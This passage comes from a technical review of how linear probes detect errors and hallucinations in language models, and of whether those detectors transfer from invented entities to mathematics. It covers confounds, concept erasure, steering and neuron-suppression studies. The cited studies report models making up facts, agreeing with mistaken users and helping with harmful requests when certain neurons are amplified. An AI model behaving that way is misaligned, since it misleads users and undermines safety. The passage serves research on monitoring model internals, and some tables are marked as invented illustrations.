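If a probe trained on a second model reading the text also detects errors, then errors can be detected without access to the writer's private uncertainty. The original probe may still use that uncertainty, because the two probes are different detectors. They could have similar AUCs even if the writer's probe relied mostly on the writer's uncertainty and the reader's probe relied mostly on something else.

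If the writer invents an unlikely date, the reader may also give that date a low probability, since both models learned from similar text. This surprise, the low probability a reader gives to the tokens it reads, can replace much of the writer's uncertainty as a signal. It could also explain the result on contradictory stories, because "Jack went to get a haircut" is unlikely after "Jack is bald". Jayasekara and colleagues found that fine-tuning readers on coherent stories from the same set raised the probe's F1 by 0.10 to 0.17. Such training would probably make a contradictory ending more surprising, although it might also help the model represent support.

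*The Confidence Manifold* shows that errors can be much easier to detect in supplied answers than in a model's own. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a detector on Qwen2-7B scored 0.957 when the researchers supplied the right and wrong answers, but the same detector scored 0.688 when the model chose its own. The model would never have picked many of the supplied wrong answers, whereas it found its own wrong answers likely. Surprise therefore plausibly explains part of the difference, and tests with supplied text should compare answers that are equally surprising to the model reading them.

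World knowledge is harder to classify as a confound. If a reader has learned the correct date, its hidden state may encode that a wrong date lacks support, which is what the shared-representation explanation requires. Style would be the more likely explanation if a reader did well on claims it could not check. To test this in mathematics, a researcher could choose a reader that cannot solve the problems or verify the steps, and measure how much of the probe's AUC remains. None of the studies above did this with an entity probe.

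### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only baseline, such as the transfer floor, trains a classifier on the text and the probe's training labels, without hidden states. It is hard to choose a classifier of the right strength. One that counts words can pick up length, hedging and recurring phrases, but it can't check a calculation. A large language model can pick up these features and also check calculations, so its success would not show that style was enough to identify the errors.

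On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues compared their probe with several systems that receive the document, the question and the answer as text:

| Detector | AUC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.664 |
| MiniCheck, a model trained to verify claims against a document | 0.663 |
| LettuceDetect, smaller version, trained on RAGTruth | 0.840 |
| LettuceDetect, larger version, trained on RAGTruth | 0.864 |
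| Linear probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 |

MiniCheck did no better than length. LettuceDetect, which was trained on the same human annotations as the probe, came within 0.03 of the probe's AUC, so a much smaller model must be able to get most of the information the probe needs by reading the text. Averaging the scores of LettuceDetect and the probe raised the AUC to 0.924, which shows that they caught partly different errors.

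Asking a model directly about its text is another useful baseline. Rathmayr and colleagues asked their reader models whether any part of an answer lacked support in the document. The replies scored between 0.418 and 0.728, well below the probes on the same models. The study used only one prompt, and the lowest score, which is below chance, suggests that the prompt worked badly for at least one model.

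Obeso and colleagues tried harder to make this baseline work. They asked their models whether particular sentences in their earlier answers contained hallucinations, and got AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models on labelled sentences helped only slightly. If the labels had followed an obvious style in the text, fine-tuning should have taught the models to recognise it, so the weak result is some evidence against a simple stylistic explanation for the entity probe. This evidence concerns the factual answers and not MATH.

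### Random labels

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe was memorising its training examples. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

Shuffling labels among the examples is a simpler check. Zolfaghari did this ten times and got AUCs of 0.495 to 0.500. With shuffled labels, even a probe that memorises its training examples should score about 0.5 on new ones, so a higher score usually means information has leaked from the training set into the test set. Zolfaghari found such a leak in the experiment with models fine-tuned on random data, where identical or nearly identical hidden states appeared in both sets. Keeping these duplicates in the same set removed the leak.

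Even a linear probe can memorise its training data heavily. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe on Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test set before they limited its capacity. But a probe can't have memorised answers from a domain it has never seen, so memorising is an unlikely explanation for good transfer.

Training a probe on the suspected confound would be a more informative test of transfer. A researcher could train a probe to separate long from short answers, using only correct answers about entities, and then test whether it detects mathematical errors. If it did as well as the error detector, length would be enough to explain the transfer. Marks and Tegmark used this approach when they trained a probe on likely and unlikely text with no factual content.

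### Labels that follow the same habits

A probe can also learn the habits of whoever labelled its training data. In the study by Obeso and colleagues, Claude labelled both the training answers and the medical answers in HealthBench. Its instructions were to ignore small technicalities and look for things the model had "clearly bullshitted". A probe that had learned what sounds invented to Claude would score well on both sets, even where Claude's labels were wrong.

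The MATH labels came from a different procedure, so Claude's habits with entities can't directly explain the transfer to mathematics. MATH is a better test than HealthBench in this respect, although its maximum-score rule makes length a bigger concern.

Automatic judges can introduce their own confounds. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, half of each are long, and a judge marks 20% of the long right answers as wrong. Length is unrelated to correctness here, but a detector that flags every long answer would score an AUC of 0.55 against the judge's labels. *The Confidence Manifold* cites work by Santilli and others showing that the choice of judge can substantially change measured performance. It also reports no AUC for a set of 300 free-form answers from Qwen2-7B, because a keyword method and a language model agreed so poorly on the labels. Judges have less room to disagree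 when they check a final number in mathematics.

Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained and tested on RAGTruth might follow the annotators' conventions instead of detecting lack of support, so they also tested it on HaluEval, which has different labels. It scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on answers to questions, depending on the reader, but only 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The result on questions is evidence that the probe learned more than RAGTruth's conventions. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so the drop on summaries could come from the labels, the texts or both.

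They also trained four probes on a different type of error, using ordinary question answering without a source document, where each answer's label depended on how much its words overlapped with a reference. These probes scored 0.642, 0.662, 0.706 and 0.723 on RAGTruth. They used other layers and compressed versions of the models, which may have lowered the scores. All four scores are above 0.5 and would usually count as successful transfer, but two are no higher than the 0.664 achieved by answer length alone on the same test set.

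## Erasing a candidate signal and testing transfer again

Comparing answers with equal entropy controls for uncertainty only as well as entropy measures it. Erasure instead alters the hidden states so that no linear probe can predict uncertainty from them. The researcher then retrains the error detector and checks whether it still transfers. If it does, the two domains must share some other signal.

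### Iterative nullspace projection

A method from *Null It Out* (2020), iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts with an ordinary linear probe for the unwanted property. To erase uncertainty, the researcher trains a probe with weights w to separate uncertain from confident answers, then multiplies every hidden state by

P = I − ww′/(w′w)

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of each hidden state that lies along w, so the probe now gives every answer the same score. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered states, removes its direction too, and repeats until no new probe beats chance.

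Erasing one direction is rarely enough to remove a signal. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a hidden state that stores the same value twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. Jiang tested this on small models trained to track quantities such as the nesting depth of brackets. After one direction was removed, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

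Projection also removes whatever else lies along w. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the uncertainty probe has weights w = (4, 3). Wrong answers average 2 units further along the first coordinate than right ones, a difference of (2, 0), and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Since w′w = 25, P has the rows (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). Multiplying (2, 0) by P gives (0.72, −0.96), whose length is 1.2. Erasing uncertainty therefore shrinks the gap between wrong and right answers by 40%, and the best linear detector's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.80.

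The loss depends on the cosine c between the two directions, because the gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − c²):

| Cosine between error and uncertainty | Gap left | AUC left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic is the same whether the projection has removed a confound or part of the model's representation of support.

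### LEACE, the smallest sufficient change

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which needs no repetition. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the groups have the same average hidden state. To erase a property with two values, it is therefore enough to remove the difference δ between the two averages. In this case the formula reduces to

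h_new = h − δ × [δ′Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δ′Σ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average hidden state and Σ the covariance matrix. The method rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the direction that separates the groups, and undoes the rescaling.

Suppose δ = (1, 1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1. LEACE moves a hidden state at (2, 0), measured from the average, to (1.6, −0.4). Projecting straight along δ, as P does, moves it to (1, −1). Over all hidden states, the average squared distance moved is 1.6 with LEACE and 2.5 with the straight projection. No other linear change that equalizes the averages gives a smaller average squared distance than LEACE.

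LEACE removes one direction for a two-valued property, while INLP may remove dozens. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the methods on BERT, an older language model, and found that INLP disturbed the model much more than LEACE did.

The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new data the remaining squared difference between the averages grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. The smaller Llama model in the study by Obeso and colleagues has 4,096 dimensions, and their mathematics test had 500 solutions, so an eraser fitted on one hidden state from each solution would be unreliable.

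### An experiment for entities and mathematics

The test that the case of invented entities and wrong mathematics calls for could run as follows.

1. Collect hidden states from entity answers and mathematical solutions, and measure token entropy and semantic entropy for both. These measures need no correctness labels, so the researcher can use thousands of extra problems.
2. Sort the answers into bands of entropy and fit a single LEACE map that erases the bands within each domain.
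3. Apply the map to both domains, retrain the entity detector on the altered entity data, and measure its AUC on the altered mathematics. Also run the original detector on the altered states without retraining.
4. Repeat step 3 with random subspaces of the same rank, meaning the same number of removed directions.
5. Reverse the erasure. Remove the directions that predict errors about entities, and check whether uncertainty is still readable.
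6. Train new probes for uncertainty on altered hidden states from answers that played no part in fitting the map.

Using one map for both domains matters because separate maps could distort the domains differently, which could itself spoil transfer. But a single map fitted to the pooled data without regard to domain could leave uncertainty readable within each domain. He et al. solved a similar problem in medical images with a variant of LEACE that erases a property within every group at once. With two bands of entropy and two domains, this variant would remove at most two directions.

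Retraining shows whether the domains share another usable signal, but not what the original detector relied on, so the original detector should also be run on the altered states.

Random subspaces are a weak control if they match only the rank of the erased subspace. In a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, two random directions contain about 0.05% of the squared length on average, so removing them should change almost nothing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own control, which also used a single random draw. Jiang therefore added a control using random directions along which the hidden states vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction.

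The number of random directions used for comparison also matters. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) erased a direction linked to one kind of failure on medical questions. This lowered accuracy more than erasing any of ten random directions did, and by 4.2 percentage points more than their average. With only ten random directions, a direction with nothing special about it would still cause the largest drop one time in eleven.

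Erasing the error signal and then testing for uncertainty helps describe how the two overlap. If erasing uncertainty destroys the error signal but erasing the error signal leaves uncertainty readable, the error signal probably lies inside a larger set of uncertainty directions. If each erasure destroys both signals, they are almost impossible to distinguish linearly.

For the final check, *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) trains new linear and nonlinear probes entirely on held-out data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries a wider range of classifiers, including neural networks, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, since one type may find information that another misses.

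The main possible results would mean the following:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The retrained detector still scores about 0.85 on mathematics | The domains share a signal other than linearly encoded uncertainty. It could be lack of support, but also familiarity or length. |
| It falls to about 0.5 on mathematics but still works on entities | The shared signal lies within the uncertainty directions. It could be uncertainty, or lack of support encoded along the same directions. |
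| It falls to about 0.5 in both domains | The erasure removed the whole error signal, so the result is uninformative about transfer. |
| The retrained detector transfers, but the original no longer does | The original relied on uncertainty, although another shared signal exists. |
| Well-matched random subspaces do as much damage | The loss is not specific to uncertainty. |
| New probes can still predict uncertainty | The erasure failed, so surviving transfer proves little. |

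### Erasure can harm a detector that ignores uncertainty

A partial fall in AUC is the most likely result and the hardest to interpret. He and colleagues prove that when two properties are associated, erasing one of them limits every linear score for the other. Their formulas apply to the made-up set of 1,000 mathematics answers used earlier to compare two detectors. In that set, 300 of the 450 uncertain answers (67%) and 100 of the 550 confident ones (18%) were wrong.

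Suppose a detector scores wrong answers higher than right ones by an amount d, whether or not the model is uncertain. The uncertain group contains more wrong answers, so its average score is higher by 0.67d − 0.18d, or about 0.48d using unrounded proportions. After LEACE, no linear score can have different averages in the two groups. A detector that still works has to compensate, for example by scoring uncertain answers 0.48d lower than confident answers of the same correctness.

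If scores are normally distributed and the detector's AUC among equally uncertain answers stays at 0.75, its overall AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.69. Most of the drop comes from pairs of an uncertain wrong answer and a confident right one. These make up 56% of all pairs, and their AUC falls to 0.64. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for proof that the detector had relied on uncertainty, even though it had not used it.

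The remedy is to erase uncertainty separately among right answers and among wrong ones. He et al. tested this on chest X-rays, where they tried to detect a collapsed lung after erasing the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing the tube separately within each diagnosis avoided most of the loss in detection that ordinary LEACE caused. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it hid the tube about as well as ordinary LEACE did.

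For entities and mathematics, the groups would be the four combinations of domain and correctness, and the map would remove at most four directions. The final check would also have to run within each group, because uncertainty would still be predictable across all the groups combined through its link with error. This version needs correctness labels for some mathematical solutions, so mathematics would no longer be completely new to the procedure, although the detector would still train only on entities.

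### Studies that came close

No published study seems to have erased a candidate signal and then retested a detector's transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* erased the directions that predict correctness, and detection fell to chance. The paper presents this as evidence that those directions are necessary, but a method designed to make correctness unpredictable will produce that result whatever the directions represent. Patel and colleagues suppressed features linked to uncertainty, but they measured the effect on the model's answers, not on a detector's transfer.

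*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) removed a different confound within one domain. A probe trained on the hidden state before the model wrote any code predicted success with an AUC of 0.881, but prompt length alone reached 0.657. The study therefore used regression to subtract the linear effect of prompt length from every coordinate of the hidden state, then retrained the probe. The same step would work for the length of a mathematical solution. Unlike LEACE, it requires the confound's value for each new example, but length is easy to measure.

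*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) split the last token's hidden state into a part that strongly affects the output probabilities and a remainder that affects them only weakly. A probe on the remainder alone predicted correctness well, so information about correctness remains after the directions that most affect the output are removed. But combining the two parts improved prediction very little over using the first part alone. They seem to contain largely the same information about correctness, so a detector could still work after one part is erased without having learned a different signal.

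The closest study, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), tested a different confound, the model's own judgement of an answer. It compared wrong answers that the model endorsed with right answers that it rejected. In all eight cross-domain tests, a direction fitted only to correctness labels in one domain tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers in another domain as more correct than the rejected right ones, with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.87.

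The signal that transferred there was mostly the model's verdict on the answer. This is a problem for a detector meant to track truth, but less of one for the shared-representation explanation, which concerns whether the model represents an answer as supported. If the model rejects an answer because it represents that answer as unsupported, a probe that tracks the verdict may be detecting lack of support. It could also be detecting low confidence, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

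### Shared and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues used erasure to look for directions that differ in how broadly they apply. Their probes had worked across five types of truth but mostly failed on two kinds of lying, possibly because each probe mixed general and specific directions.

They separated these with a two-stage form of INLP. In the first stage, they trained a probe on all domains together, projected out its direction and repeated. Each of the first five directions worked well in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a set about insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. In the second stage, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others.

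So directions that work everywhere can exist alongside directions that work in only one domain. The split depends partly on the procedure. The main text gives the number of shared directions removed before the second stage as 14, but an appendix gives it as 21. A direction that works only on statements about fiction might also reflect how Gemini wrote the false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain spurious features.

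In a separate test, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase the true–false difference in one of the five types, then retrained probes on every domain. Probes trained on the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but some stopped transferring to certain domains while still transferring to others. Which transfers failed depended on the type erased.

All the probes also fell to chance on the erased type, but LEACE guarantees this by making the averages of that type's true and false statements equal. The informative results come from transfer between two types that were both left out of the erasure. If removing one type's direction breaks transfer between two others, all three probably share something.

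Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results. It assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains, and less to fully general or fully specific ones. The fit penalizes the total number of dimensions, which favours sharing because one direction shared by five domains can replace five separate ones. But this penalty would favour a direction common to all domains even more, so the preference for partial sharing comes from the data.

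These experiments make it plausible that entities and mathematics share a direction that other domains lack, but they don't show what that direction represents. Ying and colleagues erased truth labels, not uncertainty, and false statements may also be less probable text, so a shared direction could represent improbability.

### A small steering effect

Ying and colleagues then tested whether such directions affect what a model does. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. For each question, they compared the right answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. The margin was

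ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

They added a scaled copy of each direction to the output of the MLP in layer 15 and measured the change in the margin. On average, domain-specific directions raised the margin by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

Both effects are small. If the right answer starts out twice as probable as the wrong one, an increase of 0.05 makes it 2.10 times as probable, and a decrease of 0.07 makes it 1.86 times. The effects were close to zero where the model initially favoured the wrong answer and largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, where it already strongly favoured the right one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence more than its answers.

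The authors suggest two explanations. The first is that the general direction may suit this test badly, because SimpleQA tests factual knowledge and the direction also contains variation related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the margin even more, which supports this explanation. The second is that the "general" direction a probe finds is a sum of several domain-specific directions, and only those affect the model's output. If so, general directions would be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

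The results don't show which of these readings is correct. The +0.05 is an average over 14 directions, some of them harmful, while the −0.07 comes from a single direction. Ying and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which matters when the effects are this small.

### What linear erasure misses

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose confident answers lie at 0 along some coordinate, and uncertain answers lie at −2 or +2 equally often. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the coordinate still identifies every uncertain answer.

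A linear detector mostly can't use such information, but it can when each MATH solution is scored by its highest-scoring token, as Obeso and colleagues did. Suppose token scores have the same average in every solution but a standard deviation of 1 in confident solutions and 1.5 in uncertain ones. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 400 is about 3 above the average in a confident solution and 4.5 above it in an uncertain one. Uncertainty would then raise the solution's score even after a perfect linear erasure. Averaging over tokens would avoid this particular problem.

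Altering saved hidden states also shows only what a detector needs, not what the model used, because the model has already produced its answer. Testing what the model used requires erasing the information while the model is running, and erasing one direction may again not be enough. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy on a task by 0.02%. Deleting the full subspace found by INLP lowered the two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces of the same size.

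### Predicting the hidden state from several properties

Erasure is awkward when properties overlap because it has to remove one of them entirely. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) proposes an encoding probe, which keeps all the properties. It uses ridge regression to predict the hidden state from many properties at once, rather than a property from the hidden state. The researcher then leaves out one property and fits the regression again. The resulting rise in unexplained variance (1 − R²) is what that property contributes beyond the others.

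How easily a probe detects a property can differ considerably from how much that property contributes to the hidden states. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet speech sounds contributed more to the hidden states than the speaker's identity. In BERT, grammatical properties improved the regression's prediction even when it already included information about the words. Probes for grammar were therefore not succeeding only because certain words tend to have certain grammatical roles. Uncertainty is a similar confound in error detection.

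Applied to errors, the regression could be

h = a + v × error + u × entropy + f × familiarity + l × length + remainder

where error is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, and a, v, u, f and l are vectors. The vector v estimates how hidden states differ between wrong and right answers when the other properties are equal. The shared-representation explanation predicts that such a direction is similar in both domains, so a researcher could fit the regression separately to entities and mathematics and compare the two estimates of v.

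Shen and colleagues did not study errors, and their results come from BERT and variants of wav2vec2, which are small and old by current standards. A detector could still use a property with a low contribution, since it needs only one direction among thousands. Noise in measured entropy would leave some of the uncertainty signal in v, as it does in a partial correlation. Any confound left out of the regression could also remain in v.

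## Intervening on the model: does the signal do anything?

An error detector's score could predict mistakes without measuring anything that affects what the model writes, just as a barometer's falling needle predicts rain but pushing the needle down doesn't cause it. To test whether the score measures something that does affect the output, researchers change hidden states while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Most of the erasure experiments so far altered saved hidden states, so they could only test the detector.

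An intervention breaks the usual link between a signal and its causes. In ordinary data, an obscure subject may raise a probe's score and also make the model hedge, so the two occur together even if neither affects the other. But if a researcher raises the score by hand on a question about a famous person and the model starts to hedge, obscurity can't explain the hedging.

### Steering, suppression and patching

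Steering adds a direction to the hidden state:

h_new = h + αd

Here d is a direction of length 1 and α is the size of the push. A small push may do nothing, while a large one can create states that the model never computes by itself. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) used pushes about twice as long as the hidden state. If such a push is perpendicular to the state, the result is 2.2 times as long as the original and has a cosine of 0.45 with it. Almost any push of that size might disrupt the output, so experiments need pushes of the same size in random directions as a control.

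Suppression takes a signal away. A researcher can multiply the activity of a neuron or feature by zero, or remove a direction from the model's weights:

W_new = W − (Wd)d′

where each row of W is a vector that a layer can add to the hidden state. After this change, no layer can write anything along d. Suppression tests whether the model needs a signal, and steering tests whether the signal is enough to change its behaviour.

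Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Suppose a model answers a question about a famous film in one run and an invented film in another. The researcher copies the state at the title from the first run into the second, then measures how much of the difference in output this restores:

recovered = (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched)

Each term is the difference between the logits of two possible answers. If this difference is 4 in the source run, −1 in the unpatched run and 3 after patching, the patch recovers 4/5 of the effect.

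Patching uses states that the model really computed, which avoids oversized pushes. But a whole hidden state also carries the subject, the wording and the likely continuation. To transfer only the signal of interest, a researcher can copy just the part along d:

h_new = h + [(h_source − h)·d] d

### From invented entities to mathematics

The most direct test of the shared-representation explanation would be to change the signal found on entities and check for the predicted effect on mathematics.

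1. Write claims about little-known or invented people, each with two prompts. For the claim that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, one prompt could contain a register entry giving her birthplace, and the other an entry giving her job. The name is equally rare in both, but only the first prompt supports the claim.
2. Take d as the average difference between the hidden states at the unsupported and supported claims. Check that adding it makes the model withdraw claims about entities.
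3. Let the model solve mathematics problems. Without any further fitting, change the component along d at its answers.
4. Ask the model to check each answer, and record whether it withdraws it.
5. Repeat this with random directions of equal size, with directions fitted to uncertainty and length, and with a direction fitted to mathematics.

Suppose the model has correctly answered that 17 × 24 is 408. If the researcher patches in the component from an unsupported claim about Johnston, the model should become more likely to doubt its answer. If it has instead answered 418, patching in the component from a supported claim should make it more likely to defend the mistake. Testing both directions helps because damage from the intervention might also make the model withdraw more answers, but is less likely to make it defend wrong ones more firmly.

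The following results are invented:

| Direction added at the answer | Entity claims withdrawn | Mathematical answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% |
| Random directions (average) | 12% | 14% |
| Fitted to entities | 60% | 45% |
| Fitted to mathematics | 42% | 55% |
| Fitted to uncertainty | 38% | 44% |

On mathematics, steering with the entity direction causes 31 percentage points more withdrawals than steering with random directions. That is about three quarters of the 41-point increase from the direction fitted to mathematics, so the effect transfers. But the uncertainty direction produces a 30-point increase, so the transferred effect could be due to uncertainty. The next step would be to remove the uncertainty direction from the entity direction and steer with the rest, although this, like erasure, might also remove part of the representation of support.

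The direction fitted to mathematics shows how large an effect is possible. If it had no effect either, the entity direction's failure would mean very little.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Familiarity has the best-documented causal role of the candidate signals. In work first posted in 2024, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on the names of known entities but not unknown ones, or the reverse, and chose those that best separated the two groups across all four types.

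One feature was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and its counterpart was active on the real name and titles. The features also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers found the features in the base model, then changed them in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question about unknown entities, whatever their type. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to make up a birth date for a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. For comparison, the researchers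 also tested ten random features at the same layer and strength. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect recall. Normally, early attention heads gather information about a name at its last token, and later heads move facts about the entity to the end of the question. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the later heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was well known. This fits the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, who blocked attention from a person's name to see which answers depended on it.

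Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that determines whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model declines by default, and features for known entities suppress this default. A model with such a circuit could invent an answer if a name were familiar enough to suppress the default but the model had learned little else about it.

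Familiarity is therefore a serious alternative explanation to lack of support. A probe trained on invented entities could detect the unknown-entity signal, and steering along the probe's direction could change behaviour by altering that signal.

But this signal can't represent support for a particular claim, because the model computes it at the name, before making the claim. The signal is the same whether the model goes on to write that LeBron James was born in Akron or in Boston. For example, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model, when prompted in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering the entity features works on this false answer too.

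The LeBron James example also shows why refusals are a poor outcome to measure in the mathematics test. Pushing the model strongly towards declining could make it refuse any question, including one it can answer. It would be better evidence if the model withdrew a particular answer but still attempted other problems.

Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that looks less tied to names. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, it was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements that something was unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. If turning up this feature made a model doubt its calculations, that would be some evidence that recalling facts and calculating share a signal. However, Ferrando and colleagues found the feature using only questions about films, cities and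 songs, and they caution that the kind of self-knowledge they found may be specific to recalling facts.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal in individual MLP neurons. They asked six models each trivia question ten times, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They divided the length of the vector each neuron added to the MLP's output by the length of the whole output. They then selected the most useful neurons with a logistic regression that penalized non-zero weights.

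Fewer than 0.1% of neurons were enough to predict hallucinations, and in some models about one in 100,000 was enough. Classifiers using these neurons were 70% to 84% accurate on new trivia questions and 66% to 76% on biomedical ones. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine, accuracy was between 72% and 97% for five of the models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of the two main models in the study by Obeso and colleagues, it was 43%, lower than the 51% achieved with random neurons.

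Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by factors between 0 and 3. With the neurons turned up, the models were generally more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading documents, give up a correct answer when the user disagreed, and help with harmful requests. Turning the neurons down had the opposite effect. The trend was not always steady, though. For example, as the factor rose, Gemma-3-4B agreed with mistaken users more often at first, then less often.

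Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. This is another possible confound, because a detector trained on invented entities may measure how strongly the model persists in giving an answer, and a model may also persist when it can't solve a mathematics problem. The four tests of compliance did not include mathematics, so this is a conjecture.

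### Different neurons, similar signal

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that the selected neurons are not unique. They repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, its medical version, using three question sets: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into a search engine. The regression selected two to ten of the 348,160 neurons. With Gemma, detection worked well on TriviaQA (AUC 0.81) and BioASQ (0.97), but less well on NQ-Open (0.63).

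Of the 22 neurons selected in the three Gemma tests, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the selection. When two neurons have nearly the same activity, the penalty is the same whether one gets all the weight or they share it, so small differences in the data can determine which one the regression keeps. Resampling the training data changed many of the selected neurons, and the average overlap between selections was 0.45 to 0.69. Vaddi and Vaddi had seen similar instability when they changed only the random seed.

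The neurons selected for BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap. Yet a classifier trained on BioASQ scored 0.65 on NQ-Open, and one trained on NQ-Open scored 0.81 on BioASQ. Different neurons can represent the same correlated cluster, so finding different neurons for invented entities and wrong mathematics would not show that the model has no common signal.

Cavus and colleagues also suppressed the neurons as a group. On TriviaQA, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% after suppressing random neurons from the same layers. On BioASQ, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. They conclude that the neurons have a causal effect as a group, even though no particular neuron is special.

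The evidence for this is modest. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons produced more than half the drop that suppressing the selected neurons did. The reported significance tests compare suppression to no intervention, so they don't show that suppressing the selected neurons did more damage than suppressing random ones.

Suppressing "hallucination neurons" made the models less accurate, which is also odd. The scoring rules used to select the neurons counted refusals as wrong answers. If the same rules applied here, a less compliant model would lose points by refusing questions it could have answered. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether other abilities suffered, and they acknowledge that general damage to the models could explain the drop in accuracy.

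### A scholar in the year 1500

A signal can follow a model's answers closely and still have little effect on them. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then accepted 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes also rated these statements as more true.

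Researchers had already studied whether role-play changes a model's internal representation of truth or only its words. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives the example of a model that plays Darwin in 1882 and denies all knowledge of DNA. In Ghosh's experiment, the probe scores alone would suggest that role-play changes the representation and that the answers follow from that change.

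When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0% to 13%. If the persona raised acceptance of the old falsehoods from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction in that effect would lower acceptance only to about 57%. A second probe, at the position where the model generates its answer, correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The persona apparently influences the probe scores and the answers by mostly separate routes.

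Ghosh is less certain about this mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes. The models may contain other copies of the same information, as in Jiang's experiments.

The result is also better evidence of what the truth directions do than of what they encode. Telling the model to play a scholar of 1500 arguably gives it a context that supports the beliefs of that time, so a probe that detected support should follow the persona. An error detector for entities and mathematics could likewise detect support in both domains even if the model doesn't use the detector's direction to decide what to write.

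### Shared circuits in arithmetic

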